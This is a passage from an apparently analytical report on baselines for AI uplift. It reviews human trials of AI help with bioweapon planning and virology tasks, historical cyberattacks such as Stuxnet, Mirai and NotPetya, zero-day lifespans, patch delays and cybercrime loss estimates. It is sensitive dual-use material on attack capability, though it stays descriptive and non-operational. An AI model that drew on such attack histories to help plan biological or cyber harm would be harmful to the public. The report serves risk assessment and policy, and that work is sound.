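Newer models have made a much larger difference to written plans. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than those with only the internet. Each group had 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human trial, apparently leaving out OpenAI's earlier study.

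Anthropic ran a virology trial for a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a summary of that model's safety evaluations, reports that the control group averaged 27% of the available marks, compared with 68% for the best AI-assisted group. Participants with Mythos Preview still made 4.3 critical errors on average. Comparing the 27% with the RAND teams' 3.52 out of 9 can't show whether people without AI have improved since 2023, because the tasks and scoring were too different.

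Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, worked either only with AI or only without it. People without AI got about 5% of the answers right, and people with it got more than 17%, or about 3.4 times the accuracy. The paper gives the increase in accuracy as 4.16 times, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one).

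In their study, novices with only the internet scored 5% on a test of practical virology problems, while experts with the internet but no AI scored 22%. Novices with AI scored 28%, higher than the experts without it.

In one exception, a long virology task, the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given all participants the most important scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is tentative. If they are right about the paper, a control group's score depends heavily on how much material it is given, as well as on what its members know.

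| Trial | Participants and time | Result | Uncertainty about AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three, seven weeks | Plans scored 3.52 out of 9 without AI, 3.30 with it | From about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 better |
| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students, up to five hours | AI added 0.88 points out of 10 for experts, 0.25 for students | Not significant after correction |
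| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks | 6.6% completed the core sequence without AI, 5.2% with it | Success rate multiplied by 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | About 5% correct without AI, over 17% with it | Odds multiplied by 2.63 to 6.87 |

The intervals in the last column are 95% intervals, and the one for Mouton and colleagues is calculated from the team scores they published.

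The trials are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Peppin and colleagues noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in most of the early trials, including RAND's and OpenAI's. The consulting firm Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024 and graded Anthropic's 2025 trial. This overlap isn't improper, since few firms have the expertise, but a mistaken view of what makes a plan workable could affect several results in the same way.

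### From volunteers to attackers

The 6.6% from the laboratory trial probably can't be used in the risk formula as a novice's chance of success, because the participants never had to do the whole job. They did not have to find a laboratory, buy supplies, combine the steps into one project or hide what they were doing, and the organisers had simplified some of the tasks.

Each step the trial left out lowers the chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that one novice in five could set up a laboratory and one in five of those could obtain the materials without being caught. The overall chance would then be 0.066 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.26%, compared with the trial's 6.6%. This still leaves out everything an attacker would have to do afterwards.

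Other features of the trial shift the estimate in the opposite direction. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks, and someone who failed in that time might succeed in a year. They also could not study at home, send an email or post a question on a forum. A novice in 2022 could have done all three, so in this respect the control group had less help than people had before AI.

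The participants were also volunteers paid by the hour. Most were undergraduates from the Boston area, and half were studying biological subjects. Twenty-five of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as not having finished. In the control group, 62.5% of those who attended regularly succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55% of the whole group. A determined attacker might persist longer than these students, but the students may well learn faster than the average would-be attacker. No trial can recruit people who want to cause an epidemic, so larger samples will not remove this uncertainty.

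If the main danger comes from specialists, most of these trials also tested the wrong people. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, most of the biosecurity experts interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. The main exception among the trials is OpenAI's, which included 50 biologists, but they only answered questions in writing.

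### Keeping AI out of the control group

A control group without AI was fairly easy to arrange in 2023. It is harder now because search engines put AI-written answers above their ordinary results, so participants can use a language model without meaning to. OpenAI disqualified anyone in the control group who used a chatbot or an AI search feature, and a supervisor watched the experts' screens. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools and search summaries on the participants' devices and on the network. Zhang and colleagues told their control participants to use a search setting that leaves out Google's AI summaries, but can't rule out that some of them used AI elsewhere.

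Contamination, where members of the control group use AI, makes the baseline look too high and AI's effect too small. For example, if 5% of people would succeed without AI and 15% with it, and a fifth of the control group secretly used AI and got its full benefit, the group's success rate would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. AI would then appear to roughly double the success rate, when it actually triples it.

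AI use by the control group seems to have been a minor problem in the laboratory trial. Four of the 76 control participants admitted to using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. However, participants may under-report breaking the rules.

No filter can remove what participants have already learned from AI, or all the ordinary web pages written with a chatbot. About half the students in OpenAI's trial were already using language models every day. Later control groups probably had even more experience with them, so their results show how people in a world with AI perform when they temporarily lose access to it. The earliest control groups are less affected by AI and so better suited to a 2022 baseline, but they are also among the smallest.

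### How developers judge their 2026 models

Developers have become less willing to say that their models add little to the risk. Transformer reported that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and the higher threshold, CB-2, concerns help with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic considered the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how far this held.

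Anthropic's most capable models are closer to the higher threshold. According to *Claude Fable 5*, the system card that also covers Claude Mythos 5, the company decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's level of concern is consistent with the laboratory trial having found little uplift. That trial used models from mid-2025 and tested whether novices could finish a physical task. Anthropic also considers well-resourced attackers and gives weight to written work, where the gains are large. It has said it is not sure how the uplift it measures in an evaluation translates into the real world.

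Without a good baseline, these judgements are also hard to quantify. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express developers' thresholds as marginal risk, measured in expected harm per year. They produced a provisional calculation for cyberattacks, but judged the public evidence on biology "too thin to support a quantitative floor".

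## Major computer attacks from 1988 to 2022

There is much more evidence about computer attacks than about biological ones. Hackers had been attacking networks for more than thirty years before ChatGPT, and investigators have reconstructed many of these attacks in detail. The best-known cases show what attackers with very different amounts of skill and money could do without AI.

### The scale of operational capacity

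Comparing these attackers requires some measure of the resources behind an attack. Sella Nevo and five co-authors devised one in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for RAND (2024) on how well AI companies would have to protect their models from theft. They drew on interviews with 32 experts. Their scale has five levels of operational capacity (OC), and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report from RAND, reprints the definitions:

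| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and untargeted attacks by experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, and also insiders |
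| OC4 | 100 people, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Many of the leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest priorities of the most capable states |

The levels are thresholds on a continuum. They describe operations rather than the attackers, so a government that spends a week on a careless attack is working near the bottom of the scale. The budget covers only the operation itself, and a state that already has tools and staff can do a lot with a small budget. Placing historical attacks on a scale designed for the theft of AI models therefore takes some judgement.

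In their no-AI baseline, Murray and colleagues assign phishing to OC1, ransomware to OC3, sabotage of infrastructure to OC4 and espionage against governments to OC5, but the historical cases fit these levels less neatly.

### The Morris worm and Slammer

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on the internet, which then mainly connected researchers. It exploited two software flaws and lax password management, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). Within hours it had reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers and disrupted most of America's major research centres. It did no permanent damage, but its copies used so much computing power that many machines stopped working.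 University experts removed it from most sites within two days.

The estimate that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers is shaky. The programmer Paul Graham later recalled being present when someone guessed that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them.

One capable programmer working for a few weeks fits OC2. *The internet worm*, an analysis in NASA's archive, attributes the worm to a knowledgeable insider. It also cautions that an attack on an open network reveals little about the weaknesses of the closed networks used for critical operations.

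Slammer, a worm that attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software, appeared on 25 January 2003 and spread far faster than earlier worms. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected machines, but their monitors could not detect every infection.

Worms like these spread exponentially at first, because each infected computer scans for others to infect. Growth slows once most vulnerable computers are infected. The number of computers infected by Code Red, a 2001 worm, initially doubled every 37 minutes. Spreading from one computer to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings (2¹⁶ = 65,536), or about ten hours at that rate. Slammer was roughly a hundred times faster, so it would take about six minutes.

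Slammer had no harmful payload, but it clogged networks with traffic. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, and emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington, could not use their data-entry terminals. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) compares published damage estimates for 24 major computer incidents and finds that most estimates for Slammer are close to $1 billion. Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but hardly limited the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every computer it could.

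Nobody has identified Slammer's author. Moore and colleagues judged the programming decent but unremarkable. The author had copied much of the code from a published example and made three minor mistakes. Because the scale rates operations, we can put Slammer at OC1 or OC2 without knowing who wrote it.

Murray and colleagues left out attacks on critical infrastructure by OC1 hackers because they considered them unrealistic. They may be right about deliberate attacks on a chosen power station or hospital. But the Slammer worm, which required roughly OC1 skill, disrupted banks, airlines and an emergency service, possibly without its author intending to. A baseline that includes only deliberate attacks on infrastructure misses this kind of harm.

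### Stuxnet

In June 2010 a Belarusian security company discovered a worm, later named Stuxnet, on a customer's computers in Iran. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it damaged centrifuges by interfering with the plant's operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially acknowledged it.

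Stuxnet used four zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and reached computers not connected to the internet. It was designed to work slowly, and the earliest known version dates from 2007 or before. Outside estimates suggest it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed, and Iran replaced them within months. The worm infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but did little harm elsewhere because it acted only on equipment that matched the plant's. Software companies fixed the flaws after the worm was discovered, and its developers had programmed it to stop spreading in 2012.

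OC5, the top of the scale, is the most plausible level for Stuxnet because the attackers needed more than programming skill. They needed detailed intelligence about a secret plant, and the *New York Times* reported that they tested the worm on real centrifuges. The programming alone was close to OC3. Symantec, a security company that analysed the code, guessed that it took five to ten core developers about six months, plus testers and managers. RAND lists Iran's nuclear programme among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

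Once Stuxnet was public, criminals could study it, and they began writing software that exploited one of the same flaws. The Russian security company Kaspersky was still detecting attacks on that flaw years later. Criminals could not copy the intelligence about Natanz that Stuxnet relied on, and nobody is known to have repeated the attack on another enrichment plant.

### Mirai

In 2016 Paras Jha, a student at Rutgers University, and two other young men built Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices that one operator controls). It consisted mostly of cameras, home routers and video recorders whose owners had never changed the default passwords. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues found that Mirai took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and controlled about 600,000 at its peak.

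The three used Mirai for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that real visitors can't reach it. They had started out in the business of attacking and protecting servers for the video game *Minecraft*. Their skills and resources suggest they were at level OC2.

At the end of September 2016 Jha published Mirai's code, and other people soon used it. Three weeks later an attack using a version of Mirai hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. In November a British hacker using another version knocked about 900,000 German routers offline.

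Mirai declined gradually. Rival operators competed for the same devices, which split the botnet into smaller ones, and the three creators pleaded guilty in 2017. They avoided prison partly by helping the FBI with other cases. New versions kept circulating for years because the devices were still in people's homes and many still had weak passwords.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two most famous attacks of 2017 relied on EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed to exploit a flaw in Windows. An unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

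WannaCry, a ransomware worm, began spreading on 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries over one weekend. It disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. Johansmeyer uses an estimate of $4 billion for the damage. The American and British governments attributed the attack to North Korea. The attackers made only about $140,000, because few victims paid.

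Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, largely stopped WannaCry on its first day by registering a web address he found in its code, which turned out to be an off switch. A state was behind the attack, but the weak payment system and easily found off switch suggest an operation no higher than OC3. The NSA had developed the most difficult part, a reliable way into unpatched Windows computers.

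NotPetya followed on 27 June. Hackers from Russian military intelligence had taken control of the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program and used it to reach the program's customers. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their data back. It combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a password-extracting tool that a French researcher had created in 2011, according to a case study by Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022). The extracted passwords allowed NotPetya to spread even to computers that had Microsoft's patch.

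NotPetya paralysed Ukrainian banks, ministries and companies within hours, then spread through company networks to more than sixty other countries. Maersk, a Danish company with almost a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Maersk recovered partly by luck, because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected the only surviving copy of some essential data. NotPetya had no kill switch, but it spread mainly within connected company networks, so it slowed down once it had gone through the companies linked to its first victims. The months of preparation and the involvement of a military intelligence service suggest OC4, even though the attackers took two of their main tools from elsewhere.

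### Ransomware as a business

The attacks described so far were mostly one-off events. Ransomware became a continuing industry because criminals divided up the work. In ransomware as a service, developers write the software, run the payment site and often handle the negotiations. Affiliates carry out the break-ins and usually keep 70% to 80% of the ransom. Access brokers specialise in breaking into companies and selling the access. Lillian Ablon (2018), then a researcher at RAND, told Congress that black markets were already selling the tools and services needed for an attack.

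Some of these groups grew into sizeable businesses. Trend Micro's *Inside the Halls of a Cybercrime Business* sorts criminal groups by staff, revenue and layers of management. Small groups have up to five people, and medium-sized ones have up to 49. Conti, a mostly Russian-speaking group, was larger. Internal messages leaked in early 2022 show that it had roughly 65 to 100 salaried staff and recruited much like an ordinary company.

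Criminals also paid for research. Trend Micro's *From Bounty to Exploit* describes contests on criminal forums, with prizes for new methods of attack. Entries only had to be slightly ahead of current defences, because that was enough to make money. Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in making them sound formidable, but the contests were public.

The ransomware group Conti's attack on Ireland's health service in 2021 unfolded much more slowly than a worm attack. The intruders had been in the network for eight weeks when they locked its computers on 14 May, and hospitals across the country had to cancel appointments and go back to paper. Conti handed over the decryption key within a week without receiving a ransom, but restoring all the servers took about four months.

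Police action and internal quarrels have ended individual ransomware groups more often than they have reduced ransomware overall. DarkSide shut down soon after its software was used against Colonial Pipeline in 2021. Conti broke up in 2022 after the leak, and many of its members moved to other groups. Google's security analysts observe that when the authorities disrupt one group, others offering the same service quickly replace it.

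### Borrowed abilities

Most of these attackers did not have to invent the hardest part of their attacks, and many of their victims could have protected themselves:

| Attack | Likely level | What the attackers took from others | Was protection available beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | OC2 | Little | Partly, through better passwords |
| Slammer | OC1 or OC2 | Published attack code | Yes, a patch six months old |
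| Stuxnet | OC5 | Little that is publicly known | No, the main flaws had no patch |
| Mirai | OC2 | Little at first, but later users copied the whole program | Yes, where owners could change the password |
| WannaCry | OC3 or lower | A tool stolen from the NSA | Yes, a patch two months old |
| NotPetya | OC4 | The same tool and a public password extractor | Partly, a patch three months old |
| Ransomware as a service | OC2 or OC3 | Software, stolen access and payment systems | Often |

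Automation lets one person attack thousands of computers with little more effort than attacking ten, partly because many organisations use the same software. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, points out that firms share weaknesses, so attacks on them are correlated. One unpatched flaw can therefore expose hospitals, banks and shipping companies at once.

A weak attacker's chance of success before AI therefore depended heavily on what they could copy, buy or rent. The baseline has to include rented tools, because a real novice could have rented ransomware without AI. A trial that compares a novice using AI with a novice using only a search engine may overstate AI's effect on cybercrime.

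The link between an attacker's sophistication and the complexity of the attack was already weak before AI was generally available. In July 2021 an affiliate of the ransomware group REvil attacked customers of the software company Kaseya and affected up to 1,500 businesses in one weekend. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that the link no longer holds now that AI can provide instant expertise. One of their examples is a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in early 2025.

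The REvil affiliate depended on developers who had written the software and took a share of the money. The 2025 case was new in that an AI agent could do much of that work for one person. Partners can cheat, inform the police or refuse to cooperate. Borrowed tools become less useful as people install patches, and attackers could not count on another leak like the NSA's. An AI model that writes new tools on demand would remove some of these limits, so the history of borrowing tools does not show that AI's effect must be small.

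### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

Damage figures for these attacks are much less certain than they look. The usual estimate for NotPetya is $10 billion. In February 2018, the White House statement blaming Russia for the attack mentioned only "billions of dollars" of damage (Insurance Journal, 2018). The $10 billion figure appeared that August in a *Wired* article by Andy Greenberg, who attributed it to a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, had confirmed it to him. The article did not explain how officials had calculated it.

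Companies disclosed losses that cover less than a quarter of the $10 billion total. Merck put its loss at $870 million, FedEx at $400 million, Saint-Gobain at $384 million, Maersk at $300 million, Mondelēz at $188 million and Reckitt at $129 million. These losses add up to about $2.3 billion, so the other $7.7 billion would have to come from smaller companies and from Ukrainian organisations, for which there are few public figures.

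The $10 billion total also fits badly with a well-known estimate by the security company ESET, cited by Axios, that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If both figures were right, the rest of the world would have lost $2 billion, less than the six companies lost, and Ukraine would have lost $8 billion, or about 7% of its economic output that year. ESET's percentage more likely describes where the infected computers were, in which case it doesn't show how the financial losses were distributed.

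Johansmeyer found five published estimates of what NotPetya cost. Two of them, $3 billion and $57 billion, are the ends of a range that two RAND researchers calculated, and Johansmeyer discarded both as outliers. The remaining three are close, at $8 billion to $10 billion, but the $8 billion was an off-the-cuff remark Johansmeyer had made at an insurance workshop, and the $10 billion became standard partly because the media repeated it. The discarded range, whose ends differ nineteenfold, may better reflect how little is known about the losses.

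Even the ranking of attacks by cost is doubtful. The White House called NotPetya the most costly cyberattack in history, but Johansmeyer puts the damage from MyDoom, an email worm of 2004, at $38 billion. That figure matches one from mi2g, a consulting firm whose critics accused it of spreading fear about computer attacks. Estimates of harm per success in the risk formula that rely on such figures could be several times too high or too low.

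### Attacks missing from the record

Attacks become famous because they are large, so, like the published virus experiments, famous attacks are a poor guide to how often attempts succeed. For each worm that spread like Slammer, there may have been hundreds that infected a few computers and died out. Johansmeyer's list has the same limitation because it includes only incidents that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and leaves out attacks on a single victim, however expensive. Smaller incidents attract too little attention for anyone to estimate their cost.

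The public record of attacks by states is incomplete because states usually want to remain hidden. The spies who broke into the networks of the US Office of Personnel Management and of SolarWinds customers were collecting information, and a disruptive attack, such as a worm that shuts down hospitals, would have exposed them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that estimates based only on detected operations will systematically understate how often advanced attacks happen and how feasible they are.

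The few available numbers support this. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a *Washington Post* report that RAND cites, and the leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4. The public knows of only a handful. Stuxnet was discovered because it had spread well beyond Natanz, so a more careful operation of the same size could still be secret.

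## Measurements of software flaws and cybercrime losses

By 2023, researchers, companies and police forces had published many figures on how long software flaws stay secret, how quickly attackers exploit them and how much victims of cybercrime lose. These figures cover ordinary attacks as well as famous ones, but some of the most quoted are among the least reliable.

### How long zero-days stay secret

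An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Developers of zero-day exploits rarely let outsiders count their zero-days, but two RAND researchers, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, obtained data from a private group of developers on more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. According to RAND's *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), the flaws stayed publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after the developers found them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. The developers typically needed 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

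Building the exploit therefore took up only a small part of a zero-day's life. A tool that cut the 22 days to one would lengthen the average period of use by less than 1%, but it would also let the same developers build more exploits. Speed matters much more once a flaw is public, because attackers then have to act before their targets install the patch.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw. In a given stock of zero-days, about 5.7% became public within a year, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the risk over the first ninety days was below 1%. This rate matters to governments deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for spying, because secrecy exposes the public to less danger if rivals rarely find the same flaw.

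Other estimates imply that flaws are much harder to keep secret. A 2017 Harvard study by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found that 15% to 20% of the browser and phone software flaws it examined had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The gap may come from the samples, since professional exploit developers probably look for flaws that others will miss, while the Harvard study used flaws that researchers had reported to software makers. An exploit seller interviewed for Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* also disputed the 6.9-year average and put it nearer one year.

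*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) cautions that its results apply only to collections like the one it studied. Lawfare adds that the study measured how often flaws became public, but that critics of government secrecy worry more about a foreign agency finding the same flaw and keeping it secret. No public dataset can directly measure how often this happens.

Public records can't easily replace the private data, because they seldom include the date a programmer introduced a flaw. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues had to use the date of the last major software update before the flaw's discovery instead. They assembled 233 cases by hand, sometimes relying on version histories compiled by ordinary users.

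### Disclosed flaws and the race to patch them

Once a flaw is public, it usually gets a number in an international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The table shows roughly how many new entries were added to the US government's copy of the catalogue, and Mandiant's estimates of how long attackers took, on average, to start using a flaw after its patch came out. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, leaves zero-days out of these averages.

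| Year | New flaws disclosed | Average delay before exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16,500 | 63 days |
| 2019 | 17,300 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 18,300 | 44 days |
| 2021 | 20,200 | 44 days early in the year, then 32 |
| 2022 | 25,100 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 29,000 | 5 days |

The number of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of danger. It more than doubled between 2016 and 2017, largely because many more organisations gained the right to issue CVE numbers. Attackers also ignore most flaws. Jay Jacobs and three co-authors found evidence of real attacks on only about 5.5% of those disclosed between 2009 and 2018. Disclosures rose steadily, but the number of zero-days that Google knew attackers had used fell from 106 in 2021 to 62 in 2022, then rose to 97 in 2023.

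The delay before exploitation is more informative, but the 2023 average comes from only 41 flaws. It is also biased toward short delays, because a study published one year after a patch can't include a flaw that attackers first use three years after it. Still, the average had already halved by 2022, when attackers had little help from general-purpose AI.

Defenders were slower. In its 2024 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon estimated that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. According to British government figures cited by Murray and colleagues, criminals could usually get a working exploit within a week of an important patch's release, but about 10% of devices might still lack the patch after four months.

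If organisations patch at a constant rate and half have finished after 55 days, the share still exposed after *t* days is 0.5^(*t*/55), which is 67% after 32 days and 94% after five. By this rough calculation, cutting the delay before exploitation from 32 days to five would give attackers about 1.4 times as many targets, and even instant exploitation would give them only 1.5 times as many. The number of attackers who can use the flaw could grow by far more.

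### Log4Shell

Log4Shell, the best-known software flaw of 2021, was in Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. Volunteers maintain Log4j, and developers have built it into thousands of products, so many organisations did not know they had it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, traced the flaw to a feature the volunteers accepted in July 2013. Anyone could read the code, but nobody reported the flaw until an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba did on 24 November 2021.

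The volunteers were still preparing a fix when a Chinese security firm posted about the flaw on 9 December. They released the fix the next day. Government analysts gave the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10.0, because it was easy to exploit and required no password or help from a user. One technology company saw a surge of scanning for vulnerable systems within two hours of publication. Five days later, Cloudflare, which protects websites, was recording 400 attempts a second.

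One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from flaws in Log4j, roughly what 16 people work in a year. Researchers found more flaws soon after the first, so administrators who had just finished updating had to start again.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found less exploitation of Log4Shell than many experts had predicted, and in July 2022 it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. The emergency effort may have prevented such attacks, or attackers may have had easier ways to break in. The finding is tentative, because many organisations did not record attacks through Log4j and nobody had authoritative figures. Still, a severity score describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, and multiplying it by the number of vulnerable machines would have badly overestimated the harm.

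The Board called Log4Shell "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer. Two years after the disclosure, the security company Veracode reported that 38% of the applications using Log4j that it had examined still had an insecure version. Most of those had an older version with other flaws, and only 2.8% of the applications using Log4j were vulnerable to Log4Shell. People who saw only the headline could easily have thought that more than a third of the applications were still vulnerable to Log4Shell.

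### Losses that victims report

The longest-running American series comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes complaints from the public. Gephardt Daily (2024), a Utah news site, lists the yearly losses. The last column shows each year's losses divided by the number of complaints.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 467,000 | $3.5 billion | $7,500 |
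| 2020 | 792,000 | $4.2 billion | $5,300 |
| 2021 | 847,000 | $6.9 billion | $8,100 |
| 2022 | 801,000 | $10.3 billion | $12,900 |
| 2023 | 880,000 | $12.5 billion | $14,200 |

Cybercrime losses grew by about 43% a year from 2019 to 2022, so growth alone, including the rise to $16.6 billion that the FBI (2025) reported for 2024, is not evidence of AI's effect. In 2022, losses rose by half although complaints fell by 5%. ASIS International's *U.S. Internet Crime Complaint Losses Reach Highest Point in Five Years* infers from this that individual incidents were becoming more expensive.

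Most of this money was lost to fraud rather than to computer break-ins. Investment scams took $4.57 billion in 2023, according to Security Affairs' *2023 FBI Internet Crime Report reported cybercrime losses reached $12.5 billion*. They accounted for more than half of that year's increase in reported losses. Criminals who impersonated colleagues or suppliers by email took another $2.9 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Top 5 types of cybercrimes and how they've evolved* (2024). A chatbot could help criminals commit both kinds of fraud without providing any information about software flaws.

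Ransomware, by contrast, accounted for 2,825 complaints and $59.6 million, or about 0.5% of the total, in Bitdefender's *Americans Lost $12.5 Billion to Online Fraud Last Year, FBI Reveals*. The real cost must have been far higher. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted more than $1 billion in ransom payments worldwide that year. The FBI's figure also generally leaves out lost business and the cost of repairs, and many victims never file a complaint. When the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a ransomware group, in 2022, it found that only about a fifth of Hive's victims had contacted the police.

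### Two attempts to add up the cost

Academic researchers have tried to estimate the cost of cybercrime without relying on complaints alone. Anderson, Barton and colleagues wrote *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) at the request of Britain's Ministry of Defence, after earlier, more alarming estimates had met with scepticism. They refused to give a single total and instead separated old crimes that had moved online, such as tax fraud, from crimes that the internet had changed, such as card fraud, and crimes that could not exist without it. For each type, they distinguished victims' direct losses from indirect costs and spending on defence.

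Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, puts the cost per person at hundreds of dollars for tax and benefit fraud, tens of dollars for fraud that had moved online, and about ten cents for cybercrime in the narrow sense. Defence cost around $100 per person. The choice of definition can therefore change the total more than a thousandfold, a larger effect than anyone has claimed for AI.

Criminals' income is also a poor measure of the harm they cause. The 2012 study estimated that the botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on blocking spam. A model that made spam easier to write could impose large costs on everyone else without making the spammers much richer.

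Most of the same researchers repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Phones had replaced PCs and many services had moved to the cloud, but the pattern of crime was much the same. Victim surveys had confirmed the researchers' earlier guess that about half of all property crime was online. According to their own summary, Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, payment fraud losses had doubled, but card sales had grown even faster, so fraud had fallen slightly as a share of spending.

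Both times, the researchers concluded that society should spend less on antivirus software and other precautions and more on catching criminals, especially those who run the infrastructure that other criminals use (quoted in Schneier, 2019, *The Cost of Cybercrime*). The 2019 study came out before the largest ransomware attacks on hospitals and pipelines, so its low estimate for cybercrime in the narrow sense may not hold for 2022.

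### Heavy tails

Like epidemic deaths, losses from computer attacks are heavy-tailed, which makes averages misleading. Barbosa, Chen and colleagues show this in a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's April 2024 report on financial stability, using a commercial database of more than 170,000 incidents. The median direct loss was about $0.4 million and three-quarters of the losses were below $2.8 million, but a few ran to hundreds of millions or more. The credit agency Equifax paid over $1 billion in penalties after a breach in 2017, according to the IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024).

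Suppose that 1,000 companies suffer attacks in a year. For 999 of them the loss is $0.4 million, and for one it is $2.5 billion:

total = 999 × $0.4 million + $2,500 million ≈ $2,900 million

The average loss is $2.9 million, about seven times the $0.4 million that nearly every victim lost. One company accounts for 86% of the total. A researcher who studies 100 of the companies at random has a 90% chance of missing that company and concluding that the average is $0.4 million, which is far too low. In the other 10% of cases, the sample average is about $25 million, which is far too high.

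The same problem affects comparisons over time. If AI doubled the number of ordinary attacks in this example, the total would rise by only 14%. A second $2.5 billion loss, which might happen by chance, would raise it by 86%. The median loss and the number of incidents are better for detecting a change in everyday crime, but neither would register another attack like NotPetya.

To estimate rare large losses, Barbosa and colleagues used losses from 2012 to 2021 to fit a generalised extreme value distribution, a curve engineers use for extremes such as record floods. They found that the largest loss in a country would reach about $2.5 billion once every ten years under 2021 conditions, up from $536 million under 2017 conditions. In a typical year, the largest loss would be $141 million, up from $58 million.

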